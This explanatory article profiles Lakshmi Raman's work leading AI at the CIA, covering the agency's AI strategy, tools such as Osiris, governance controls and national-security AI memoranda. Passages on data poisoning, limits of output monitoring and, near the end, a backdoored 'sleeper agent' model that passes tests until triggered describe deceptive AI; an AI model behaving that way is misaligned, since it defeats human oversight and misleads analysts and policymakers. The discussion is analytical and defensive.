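# Lakshmi Raman on artificial intelligence at the CIA

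## Who is Lakshmi Raman, and what does the CIA's AI director do?

Lakshmi Raman is a career officer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the United States' foreign intelligence service. She joined the agency as a software developer in 2002 and rose to lead its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Between February 2023 and June 2025 she gave public talks and interviews about that work. Most of the details are classified, so outsiders rely heavily on what she and a few colleagues have chosen to tell them.

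The CIA collects intelligence, analyses it for policymakers, works against foreign spies and carries out covert action when the president orders it. It is one of 18 government organisations that make up the US intelligence community, and Raman's office has built some of its systems for all of them. The agency was using AI before chatbots became popular. Bajak (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the CIA had long used machine learning in its mission and was adding generative AI.

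Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. A large language model is a generative AI system that has learned to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal, using databases and software tools. Raman also uses terms from intelligence work, such as tradecraft, which means the methods and standards by which officers collect and analyse information. Open-source intelligence is drawn from public or commercially available material, such as news reports, and is unrelated to open-source software. A CIA unit called the Open Source Enterprise gathers it for the whole intelligence community. Raman uses "human-machine teaming" to mean dividing work between officers and AI systems. A human in the loop is a person who reviews or approves what an AI system produces before it takes effect.

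### From software developer to AI director

Raman said on the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, that she is a child of immigrants. Her father had a doctorate in mathematics. Her mother worked in public health, then earned a master's degree in computer science and moved into telecommunications. Raman has a bachelor's degree from the University of Illinois in Urbana-Champaign and a master's in computer science from the University of Chicago, according to her biography in Vanderbilt University's *Summit Speakers*.

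At the CIA she wrote software "for a while", moved into management, and led increasingly large IT projects before turning to data science and analytics. In her last job before the AI post, she ran enterprise data science, where she was responsible for all the CIA's data scientists and for supplying the tools they needed. Neither she nor her biographers mention a posting as a spy or an analyst. Her background in the agency's internal technology may be why so much of what she says in public concerns platforms, access and training.

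Jennifer Ewbank, who then headed the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation, chose Raman as director of AI. Juliane Gallina succeeded Ewbank, and the CIA (2024) announced her appointment on 7 February 2024. Gallina appeared on the podcast with Raman as Raman's superior.

Raman was probably the CIA's first AI director, though no reliable source states this explicitly. According to GovCon Wire's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman* (2023), an account of a talk she gave that February, the CIA created the post in January 2022. The new director's first task was to write an AI strategy, which the head of the agency co-signed in July 2022. Raman described writing that strategy with her team, so an earlier director is unlikely if she led the work.

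The age of the office is less certain. Raman said on the podcast that it "stood up in January 2021", a year before the date GovCon Wire gives for the director's post. When her deputy, Kyle Rector, gave an interview for AFCEA's *Building a Framework for AI in Intelligence Tradecraft* in about mid-2024, he had been in the job for roughly two years. He had helped to set up the office during his first year, which suggests that it began in 2022. Perhaps the office existed in some form for a year before it had a director, but it seems more likely that Raman misspoke, because both dates are in January and Rector could hardly have helped to set up an office that had been running since the start of 2021.

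Raman's title varies by source. GovCon Wire called her director of AI in February 2023. *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech* (Bennet, 2024), which summarizes an interview from about December 2023, calls her chief AI officer, the official responsible for an agency's AI strategy and governance. The CIA used the same title on its podcast page, *Spies Supercharged* (2024). Three months later, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called her director of AI innovation, as does her undated biography, Potomac Officers Club's *Lakshmi Raman*. FedScoop's *Lakshmi Raman*, a 2024 profile, calls her director of AI. At Vanderbilt in April 2025, her title was director of the Office of Artificial Intelligence.

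The simplest reading of these titles is that Raman ran the AI office throughout and also held the title of chief AI officer from about the end of 2023, not that she was promoted from one post to another. The Potomac Officers Club and Vanderbilt biographies describe her duties in almost identical words under different titles. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Building Blocks* records that in June 2025 the organisers of a workshop billed her as both chief AI officer and AI director. Chief technology officer is a separate CIA post, first held by Nand Mulchandani.

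### The Office of Artificial Intelligence

Raman said on the podcast that she led the CIA's AI strategy and put it into effect. Her office was part of the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which the agency founded in 2015. The directorate combined data science, cyber operations and defence, software development, IT and open-source intelligence. The people who would use AI to recruit sources or write assessments mostly worked in the directorates of operations and analysis. Raman called those directorates her "mission partners" and said that her office could achieve little without them.

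Rector gave the fullest public description of what the office builds. One product is a data and model exchange, a catalogue of AI models and training datasets for the intelligence community. Each model has an entry on what it does, how its makers developed it and when an officer should use it. Rector called the exchange the first of its kind built for the community, and in 2024 it was already running on the community's classified cloud. The office was also building a "models-as-a-service" platform. Ordinarily, each team has to install and maintain the models it uses. On this platform, data scientists can host their models in one common way, and developers can connect their applications to models already running there.

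Cost is a major reason for a shared platform. Large language models take a lot of computing power, and Rector said the CIA could not expect an analyst who wants some articles summarised to have thousands of dollars to pay for it. His office was looking for a way to spread that cost.

Rector expected to offer the platform to the rest of the intelligence community from October 2024. Raman's keynote at Vanderbilt the following April gives this some support. Vanderbilt University's summary of the talk, *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025), lists a central platform for deploying models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets among the things her office had already created. The Washington Times (2025) reported from the same talk that the CIA had made various AI services available across the community, but did not name this platform as one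 of them.

The office also has a teaching role. It helped establish an internal AI Learning Center and started partnerships with universities for further training. Rector said that ordinary staff, many of whom feared AI would put them out of work, needed to know what it is, and that senior leaders needed enough context to decide where to use it first.

In a June 2025 talk, Raman argued for having a chief AI officer. Without one, she said, different parts of an agency would adopt AI piecemeal, follow the rules less closely and pay for the same work twice, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. She was defending her own job, but Larry Taxson, the CIA's digital capabilities delivery executive, raised the same worry in January 2026. He said the agency could not afford a thousand custom-built systems doing nearly the same thing, according to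 ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances.

### A strategy in three parts, then four

The July 2022 strategy had three "pillars", and Raman has described them in much the same way ever since. She said in 2023 that the plan covered targeting, collection, analysis, operations, digital innovation, science and technology, and internal business, which is nearly everything the CIA does.

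AI as an intelligence topic is the part of the strategy that covers spying on other countries' AI, and it would exist even if the CIA used no AI itself. Officers collect and analyse information about how adversaries use AI, what they plan to do with it and why.

AI as a mission enabler, as Raman defined it on the podcast, means the CIA using AI to help with "our own mission and business", a phrase broad enough to cover both espionage and finance.

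AI governance and evaluation is about accountability. The CIA needs a process for choosing and testing AI tools, and it must also follow outside rules. The outside rules Raman named in March 2024 were President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, a follow-on memo from the White House budget office, and a national security memorandum that had not yet been issued. The intelligence community later got its own directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 17 January 2025.

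Raman still described three pillars at Vanderbilt on 11 April 2025. At the GovCIO workshop on 17 June 2025, she announced a fourth, direct support to the agency's core missions. GovCIO's report of the talk gives only the weekday, so the date here comes from the GovEvents listing, *AI Building Blocks Workshop* (2025). The CIA either added the pillar between the two talks or first mentioned it publicly at the workshop.

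In June, GovCIO summarised the older "mission enabler" pillar as improving internal operations through AI. The CIA seems to have split a broad category in two, leaving internal operations under "mission enabler" and giving intelligence collection, analysis, covert action and counterintelligence their own pillar. GovCIO paraphrased Raman as calling this a shift towards embedding AI more deeply in day-to-day missions. The report of her talk contains no budget, deadline or staffing figure for the new pillar, so it is hard to judge how much changed in practice.

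She introduced a new slogan with the announcement. In 2024 the office's word had been "democratization". Rector used it for his effort to open up AI across the organisation, and GovCon Wire's *How the CIA Is Democratizing AI Access* reported Raman's talk on the same theme that March. By June 2025 she wanted to go beyond that to "commoditization". She explained that democratization meant data scientists and developers could get at AI very easily, while commoditization means AI is "available all the time", so that officers can build it into their daily work.

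The change of word shifts attention from technical staff to everyone else. It also makes the cost problem Rector described more pressing, because a tool that every officer uses all day costs far more to run than one for a few hundred specialists. The CIA appears to have kept to this course. In January 2026 Israel Soong, its deputy chief AI officer, said that redesigning how officers work would bring a greater advantage than speeding up their existing tasks. He also described putting commercial models into the tools officers already use.

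### Her public appearances, and whether she still has the post

A few of the dates below are inferred. Bennet's summary of the Federal News Network interview is dated May 2024, but Bennet invites readers to a summit in March 2024, and the article's web address places it in December 2023. The TechCrunch interview had appeared by 22 July 2024, when Li (2024) covered the same remarks in *The CIA's AI strategy*. GovCon Exec gave the date of the March 2024 summit before the event. The topics given here for the TechCrunch interview come from Digital Watch's *CIA’s Lakshmi Raman on integrating AI with intelligence work*, and those for the 2025 summit of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, come from GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

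| Date | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | Potomac Officers Club AI Summit, McLean, Virginia | The three-part strategy; AI in rival states |
| About December 2023 | Federal News Network interview | Training staff, monitoring AI, supporting analysts |
| 21 March 2024 | Potomac Officers Club AI Summit | Governance and wider access to AI |
| 28 March 2024 (release) | *The Langley Files*, CIA podcast | Her career, the strategy, AI's risks and promise |
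| 26 June 2024 | AWS Summit, Washington | Sorting large volumes of data; open-source collection |
| By 22 July 2024 | TechCrunch interview | Her career; partnership between people and machines |
| 11 April 2025 | Vanderbilt University summit | AI as a strategic necessity; competition with China |
| June 2025 | AWS Summit, Washington | Human judgement, system accreditation, AI agents |
| 17 June 2025 | GovCIO workshop, Washington | The fourth pillar; the chief AI officer's role |

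The workshop of 17 June 2025 is Raman's last known appearance in the role, and it is unclear whether she still held it in late 2026. Soong's title of deputy in January 2026 implies that the CIA had a chief AI officer, but ClearanceJobs's account of the event does not name that person. On 30 June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced that the Directorate of Digital Innovation had become a Directorate of Mission Systems. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) also describes this change. The published text of Ratcliffe's speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), mentions neither Raman nor the Office of Artificial Intelligence, so the office's place in the new structure is also uncertain.

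## What does she say the CIA uses AI for?

Most of the uses Raman describes help the CIA deal with having far more material than its officers can read. She calls this "content triage", which means sorting incoming material so that analysts reach the relevant part sooner. MeriTalk reported that she gave translation and transcription as examples at the AWS Summit in June 2024. Together, these can turn a foreign radio broadcast into English text that an analyst can search.

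Accounts differ on when this work began. Raman dates it to about 2012, when the CIA hired its first data scientists, and GovCIO Media & Research paraphrased her in June 2025 as saying "the teens". Digital Watch, summarising her TechCrunch interview, put the start at around 2000 and named language processing, computer vision and video analytics as the main areas. Both dates could be right, since the agency may have used language software for a decade before it hired data scientists. Raman joined in 2002, so she could not have seen the earlier start.

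Linda Weissgold, who retired in 2023 as the CIA's deputy director for analysis, described another of these older systems to Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. It alerted analysts outside working hours when something important seemed to have happened. The details were classified, so the alert contained only an instruction to come in and look.

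### The open-source tool

The CIA's best-documented use of generative AI is a tool to help officers follow world news. In her late 2023 interview, Raman told Federal News Network that officers were using large language models to cluster, search and summarise events in open-source material. The CIA had confirmed the project that September. Randy Nixon, who ran the Open Source Enterprise, said the tool would summarise material with citations and then answer users' questions with sources, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*.

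Raman didn't name the tool, but it is almost certainly Osiris. Ewbank's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* says that the Open Source Enterprise developed Osiris and shared it broadly within the intelligence community. Bajak reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the community's 18 organisations were using it. In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024), Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said it was the only large language model project of that scale the CIA had disclosed.

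The tool first clusters reports, meaning it groups those about the same event, and classifies them by subject. A language model then writes a summary with notes pointing to the sources. An analyst who wants more can search the underlying material or ask a chatbot about it in ordinary language.

In a hypothetical case, dockworkers in a foreign port walk out on a Monday night, and by morning local radio stations and newspapers have put out 80 reports in three languages. Software transcribes the broadcasts and translates everything into English. The tool groups the 80 reports as one event, files it under labour unrest and produces a paragraph with its sources marked. An analyst who covers the country reads the paragraph and asks the chatbot whether any report mentions soldiers. She opens the two that do, finds that one newspaper copied the other, and concludes that she has a single source. Then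 she checks the CIA's classified reporting on the army's plans and writes her draft.

The tool saved this analyst most of a morning, but she still had to notice the copied story. She also cannot tell whether the summary omitted anything important without going back to the 80 reports.

Ewbank stressed that Osiris "does not produce analytic products" and only helps a specialist make sense of a large volume of material. She also suggested using the chatbot to question assumptions or explore alternative scenarios, so it can contribute to the analyst's reasoning even if it writes none of the assessment.

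Osiris runs on unclassified data, so it is easier to share than a secret system and probably easier to attack. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified open-source intelligence system (Starks, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026). Officials said that classified material was not at risk (The Straits Times, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, 2026). The breached system may have been Osiris or another that holds similar material.

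Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that the new Directorate of Mission Systems has no open-source duties, so responsibility for the tool has probably moved since Raman described it.

### Uses on top-secret systems

At Vanderbilt in April 2025, Raman said the CIA had done "a lot of work" with generative AI on its top-secret systems for summaries, search, brainstorming and helping analysts come up with "counter-assumptions to their arguments", according to The Washington Times. She was more open than Mulchandani, who in May 2024 would not tell Bajak whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

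A counter-assumption contradicts an assumption behind an analyst's argument. For example, an analyst who expects a government to survive the year may be assuming that the army will stay loyal, and the counter-assumption is that it will not. The analyst can ask a language model for a list of counter-assumptions and see whether the argument still holds. Language models suit this task fairly well because a silly suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the analyst's time, while a false sentence in a summary could end up in a report to the president. Mulchandani similarly compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" whose odd remarks can prompt fresh thinking.

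Search is harder on classified networks than on open ones. Mulchandani told Bajak that the CIA keeps many of its datasets apart, often for legal rather than security reasons. A search tool therefore has to find what an analyst needs without revealing what that analyst isn't allowed to see. He said the agency was still looking at ways to connect its systems while keeping those limits.

Raman's account has some outside support. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said in June 2025 that making AI applications available in top-secret clouds had been a "game changer", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI in Top-Secret Clouds Is a ‘Game Changer’ for IC, DNI Says* (2025). She was speaking about the whole intelligence community, so her remark confirms that such tools exist on classified systems but not what CIA analysts do with them.

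These uses draw on the shared hosting platform and the catalogue of models and datasets that Rector described. In June 2024, Raman called such resources "foundational capabilities" and contrasted them with the tools at the "pointy edge of the spear", MeriTalk reported. She also told Federal News Network that sharing models through the catalogue encourages trust and transparency between agencies.

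Raman named two more technical uses at the AWS Summit on 10 June 2025. One was speeding up accreditation, the process by which the CIA approves a computer system as safe to use. The other was sorting network data so that a security analyst could decide which suspicious connections to block without first reading the records by hand. GovCIO Media & Research reported that the accreditation work was already under way. Raman was more tentative in AWS's transcript, *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025), where she said the CIA was "thinking about" how AI could help with accreditation and that there was "an opportunity" in network security.

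### Agents for help desks and forms

At the same event, the moderator asked Raman which AI trend excited her most, and she chose agents. She said agents could help run the CIA's help desk or fill in forms for an employee to check and submit. She also described more ambitious agents that carry out "complex, multi-step workflows" and draw on several databases. FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025) noted that she "stopped short" of connecting agents to mission applications, and MeriTalk quoted her calling these "business use cases".

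It makes sense to start with tasks like filing travel claims, because the employee who reviews the form can correct an agent's mistake, whereas a mistake in handling a foreign source could get someone killed. Raman also pointed out that an agent that gathers data from several places needs legal permission to use each one.

She had sounded bolder in April, when The Washington Times reported from Vanderbilt that she expected AI agents to be heavily involved in espionage. But the remarks it quoted were about "AI assistants" that would help analysts get through reporting from thousands of sources, and she introduced them with "I can imagine". Her examples in June were closer to something the CIA could build soon. Neither talk shows that the agency was already using agents for either purpose.

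### Does AI augment officers or replace them?

Raman has said since 2023 that the CIA wants AI to augment its officers, not replace them. In June 2024 she added that faster work would free people for "higher order work". In 2025 she said the agency had seen "measurable increases in productivity", as GovCIO Media & Research reported.

That last claim is hard to assess because she used the word "measurable" but gave no figures. She did not say which tasks had become faster, by how much, or whether the CIA had checked that quality held up, which matters because an analyst could write more reports but worse ones. The claim is plausible, since machine translation and summaries save reading time.

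Raman might have offered an example like Sable Spear, a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency operation in which a contractor used AI to trace illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Bajak reported that the operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce than human-only analysis had. These figures count leads and don't show how many were sound.

The claim about replacement combines a judgement about technology with a decision about staffing. Weissgold, who had left the agency and had less reason to reassure its staff, told Bajak that she did not expect AI to replace analysts "anytime soon". Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, gave a reason when he compared analysis to doing a jigsaw puzzle while someone steals your pieces and adds pieces from a different puzzle. Software that sorts information faster does not solve that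 kind of deception.

If AI lets one analyst do the work of two, the CIA can choose to cover more subjects or employ fewer analysts. Raman's assurance is best read as a statement of what the agency intended at the time she was speaking for it.

### Ellis's account in 2026

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a more ambitious account on 9 April 2026, speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group on AI and national security. He said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also announced plans for AI "coworkers" in analysts' software, which would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He said that within a decade, officers would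 manage teams of AI agents and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

The projects Ellis counted could be anything from a two-person trial to a system like Osiris, and he did not say how many were in regular use.

The report is more interesting because Ewbank had insisted in 2024 that Osiris did not write analytic products. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an enthusiastic blog post by someone who attended the speech, linked the report to the Directorate of Operations, whose officers recruit and handle foreign sources. The directorate's reports usually pass on what a source said and leave analysts to judge what it means. If the blog post is right, AI probably wrote up information that officers had collected, which would be a smaller step than writing an assessment. The post also said that every analytic platform would have a coworker within two years,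 while Government Executive gave the timing only as "the coming years".

Ellis insisted that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment and the part a busy policymaker is most likely to read. Choosing between "likely" and "very likely" is a large part of the thinking. An analyst can reject the suggested wording, but a ready-made draft is easy to accept an hour before the deadline.

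Raman's examples from ten months earlier were of AI agents filling in forms, while Ellis's speech was about having them work on missions, though over a long period. Models had improved in the meantime, and Ellis, as the agency's second-in-command, was also freer than Raman to announce such plans.

### A tool or a redesign?

In June 2024 Raman called AI "another tool in our toolbox", which implies that it improves the CIA's equipment without changing the job. A month earlier, Mulchandani had similarly said that "our tradecraft has not changed."

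Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, took a very different view in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a September 2026 article in the agency's own journal. He argued that the pace of generative AI was increasing the pressure for "radical change in intelligence processes". He proposed "software-defined intelligence" as a new way of thinking about all intelligence work, divided it into six forms, and called for investments and policy changes to support it. He warned that without change, the intelligence community could become obsolete before it noticed. The article presents his own argument and does not commit the CIA to anything.

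*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece that draws on Schlickenmaier, objects to using AI merely to speed up each stage of the intelligence cycle. The cycle is the traditional sequence of collecting information, processing it, analysing it, producing a report and sending it out. The piece traces its popularity to the years after the Second World War, when information was scarce. The objection applies to nearly everything Raman described. Translation speeds up processing, and summaries and counter-assumptions speed up analysis, but the stages remain in the same order.

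By June 2025 she was saying that AI could "transform some of the way that we do our trade craft", which allowed for more change than her earlier statements had. Soong went further, preferring to redesign the work rather than speed it up.

There is a good argument for keeping at least part of the old arrangement, because analysts must be able to explain where their information came from and how they reached a conclusion. Weissgold doubted that any president would accept an intelligence officer saying "the black box just told me so". A new process could drop several stages of the cycle and still need a person who can answer the president's questions.

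In June 2026, Ratcliffe took a position between the two. He promised "widespread adoption of AI" and new tools for "every officer in every position", but he also said that only people could decide which path to follow. His most concrete step was an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and connect its holdings. Either approach would need that work, because summarising tools and teams of agents both need access to the records.

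## What risks does she see, and how does she say the CIA controls them?

Raman worries about AI systems going wrong inside the CIA and about adversaries using AI against the United States. She has said far more about the agency's own systems, and when she describes a problem with them, she usually also says what the CIA does about it.

In her late 2023 interview, Raman stressed the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious material in the data a model learns from so that the model later gives skewed answers. Security staff ordinarily monitor a model's endpoints, where other software sends it requests. This can show who is using the model, but not whether its answers are sound. Raman told Federal News Network that the CIA also monitors the outputs.

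Monitoring outputs works best when someone can find the right answer. A linguist can compare a translation with the original broadcast, but nobody can check a model's assessment of a foreign minister's intentions until the minister acts. An adversary could also plant false stories in the news that a model summarises, without tampering with its training data. The summary would then mislead the reader even though the model was working properly.

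Model drift is a change in performance that occurs, even without an attacker, when the world no longer resembles the data a model learned from. A system that sorts reports on a civil war, for instance, might do a little worse each month as militias split and rename themselves. Raman says the CIA controls this risk by evaluating models continuously and training officers to notice when quality slips. Evaluators would have to keep updating their test cases, or the model would keep passing tests that no longer matched the current war. That takes skilled people, and Raman said in the same interview that demand for the agency's AI specialists exceeded the supply.

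Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. According to GovCIO Media & Research, Raman said in June 2025 that this made it "critically important" to have a person who can make a judgement at the end. However, an analyst who asks only once can judge whether the answer is plausible but can't tell whether it would change if the question were asked again.

She said that AI agents bring "probably a little bit of a bigger black box", meaning it is harder to tell why they reached a result. Her remedy is to explain the system to its users, because officers have to be able to trust it. This is probably the weakest of her controls, because researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, and a model's own explanation may not match what it did. Showing sources is more practical, since an officer can check a claim against the original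 document without understanding the model.

Raman wants extra legal and compliance checks on AI agents because they may draw on several databases at once, FedScoop reported. An officer may be allowed to see one set of records but not another. If the agent has wider access than the officer, its answer could reveal something the officer isn't allowed to know, even without showing the record itself.

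### Who decides to block a connection?

Raman's clearest example of dividing work between people and software is sorting network data. Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and security analysts block addresses that might belong to an intruder.

The software would read the records, pick out unusual connections and perhaps recommend blocking some of them. The system would block an address only after the analyst had reviewed the evidence and approved. Raman said that human judgement matters most when AI is about to take an action like this.

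Blocking a legitimate address could cut off an office in the middle of its work, while leaving a hostile one open gives an intruder more time. If the software flags 200 connections in an hour, an analyst who reviews them all has 18 seconds for each, and by the end may be approving whatever the software recommends. The CIA could let the software block an address for a few minutes while the analyst looks into it, but then the analyst would be reviewing the block only after it had taken effect.

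### Governance inside the agency

Raman says the CIA labels AI output so that readers know where it came from, and checks its systems for accuracy and bias. Her office also works with the general counsel, the agency's chief lawyer, and with its privacy and civil liberties office on questions that an engineer cannot settle alone, such as whether the CIA may use information about an American in a particular way.

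Labels are useful and easy to add, but they can become too common to notice. If AI helps with nearly every document, readers learn very little from a label disclosing it. It would help more to mark which sentences came from a model and whether anyone checked them against the sources.

In January 2026 Soong, the deputy chief AI officer, described a push towards more formal controls, including an AI governance board and an AI risk roadmap. ClearanceJobs reported that he wanted systems to be robust, reliable, secure and fair, and that he argued people won't adopt AI they don't understand or trust. The report of his talk doesn't list the board's members or describe its powers, so it is unclear whether the board could stop a project that senior officials wanted.

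### Does a person in the loop catch mistakes?

Most of these controls depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, but it is less clear how often the CIA requires a person to be involved. Raman spoke in June 2025 of having a human "at the crucial step". At Vanderbilt she said "we understand when it's important to have a human in the loop", which implies that sometimes it isn't. Soong spoke of having a person involved at the most critical points. In none of these statements did they promise that someone would review everything an AI system produces.

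In her fullest statement, as quoted by FedScoop, Raman left it to people to decide how closely to supervise a system, how much risk to accept, and "whether to intervene, if possible". The qualification "if possible" matters because a person cannot intervene in something that has already happened.

Even a reviewer with enough time may trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Speakers at a summit hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project raised this as a significant concern, according to the project's summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. They worried that people would believe an AI system's confident but possibly poisoned output. Among other things, they suggested using small language models, trained on carefully vetted data, to detect an adversary's influence before it reached a policymaker. That would at least give the reviewer a check from a system with different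 training data.

Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, made a good case for human review at the same summit. He said it lets analysts experiment widely with AI without passing unrefined output to policymakers.

A person in the loop can catch errors and be accountable for the result. Raman speaks most strongly about accountability, saying "it's really the humans who are taking on the risk". The CIA can guarantee accountability by making a named officer responsible for a decision, but this does not guarantee that the officer will spot a false sentence in a fluent summary. To show that officers usually spot such errors, the CIA would have to test them with planted ones and record how many they caught. Raman has given no such figures in public.

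### Secrecy and outside oversight

The US government itself has published some of the strongest criticism of these safeguards. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) listed the risks agencies take on when they use AI for national security, including automation bias, inadequate training, and accountability rules that might not catch deliberate or negligent misuse. He also warned that agencies might document their use of AI poorly, and that secrecy might keep the public from learning about it.

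These problems make one another worse. If an analyst trusts a bad output and the agency keeps poor records, even an internal investigator may struggle to find out what happened, and an outsider would not know there was anything to investigate. The lawyers, privacy officials and governance board that Raman and Soong described all work for the CIA. Congress's intelligence committees can examine classified programmes, but they also do much of that work in secret, so the public has to trust them as well as the agency.

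The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied Biden's memorandum, called for high-impact AI systems to be evaluated, where practicable, by someone who had not helped to develop them. It suggested the chief AI officer as a possible reviewer. At the CIA, that officer's own office builds and hosts AI systems, so the review would have had little independence in some cases.

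### What the 2024 and 2026 memoranda require

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the 2024 framework, which officials wrote to carry out Biden's memorandum.

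| Subject | October 2024 memorandum and framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officials | A chief AI officer and an AI governance board in each covered agency | Agency heads; no mention of a chief AI officer or a board |
| Banned uses | A detailed list, including some forms of profiling | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Reports based solely on AI output | Banned unless they carry a sufficient warning | No specific rule |
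| Human oversight | "Appropriate" oversight of high-impact uses; measures against overreliance | Systems must be controllable; no set point for human review |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use | Testing required; standard methods due within 120 days |
| Records | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Reporting rules left to a later policy |

The 2024 rules were weaker on human review than Raman's language might suggest. The framework's list of banned uses mentioned a human "in the loop" only for decisions about nuclear weapons. Intelligence analysis counted as high-impact if AI alone produced and distributed it, so an analyst might have taken a machine's draft out of that category by making a few edits. Agencies could also set up a process for waiving the requirements.

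Still, the rules set specific requirements. They were in force when Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report. If the report rested solely on AI output, it needed a warning to readers, and it is unclear whether it had one. The rules had also required a governance board for fifteen months when Soong described the CIA's push towards having one, which suggests the agency had been slow to carry out at least part of the memorandum.

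Trump's memorandum leaves much of the detail to later documents. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems that was consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for other federal systems. The policy doesn't appear to be public, and it may restore some of the 2024 safeguards. In the meantime, the intelligence community's January 2025 directive on AI probably still applies, because Trump told agencies to update their existing policies rather than discard them.

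Critics objected to the change within days. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, argued that Trump's memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

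The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old rules, NSM-25, "outdated" and said they had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". It described civil liberties as "non-negotiable" under the new rules and stressed that agency heads remain accountable for protecting them. This is a clear commitment to obey the law, but it doesn't meet the objection about secrecy, because an agency head can be accountable to the president without the public ever learning what an AI system did. Outsiders could at least read the 2024 framework, which also required departments to publish any categories they added to its lists of banned and high-impact uses.

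### "With care" and "smart risks"

At Vanderbilt in April 2025, Raman said the CIA should move forward "as aggressively and assertively as possible, but also with care", according to the university. Fourteen months later, Ratcliffe told an AWS audience that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said the CIA couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none existed.

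Raman and Ratcliffe both wanted the CIA to move quickly, and Raman never proposed waiting until AI was free of risk. They differed mainly over when the agency should deal with its mistakes. Most of Raman's controls are meant to prevent errors or catch them before anyone acts. Ratcliffe put more weight on correcting them afterwards, and complained that the CIA's culture had too often favoured "process over speed".

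Correcting mistakes afterwards is reasonable for a search tool that sometimes misses a document, since an officer can search again and engineers can improve the tool. It is a poor approach for software that handles the identities of foreign sources, because the CIA can't take back a name once a hostile service has it. Ratcliffe did not say which uses he had in mind. He still left the choice of direction to people, which kept the principle behind Raman's approach, but he gave fewer details about how to protect it. In the same speech he said it "would not be misplaced" to compare the capabilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons", which is hard to reconcile with learning by trial and error.

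### Her worries beyond the agency

When asked at Vanderbilt about threats in the wider world, Raman said she worried about cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and AI-assisted drug production, among other threats. The published summary of her talk gives no further detail. Her controls inside the CIA would do little about these threats, since the agency cannot evaluate or switch off another country's models. The part of her strategy that treats AI as an intelligence topic is meant for spying on those models.

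She was more uncertain about artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. She said it was "still unclear when it's going to hit" and how it would affect the public and national security. Padma Raghavan, the Vanderbilt vice provost interviewing her, then asked whether advanced AI might act as a "sleeper agent", like a spy who lives quietly in a suburb until ordered to act. "We don't know," Raman replied. "That's why it's a known unknown." The Washington Times reported the exchange.

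Her candid answer exposes a gap in the controls she described earlier. A model with a hidden trigger could pass every routine test and give sound answers for months, and monitoring its outputs would reveal nothing unusual until something set off the trigger. An attacker could create such a model by poisoning its training data, so the question was closer to the CIA's present concerns than the reference to general intelligence might suggest.

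### The breach of November 2026

One of the threats Raman listed reached the CIA's own systems in 2026. On 24 November, The New York Times reported that the breach of the open-source intelligence system had exposed information from the CIA and at least two other agencies. The version reprinted by The Straits Times identifies the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA declined to comment, so most of the details come from unnamed officials and other people familiar with the matter. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one of them as saying that the disruption was over.

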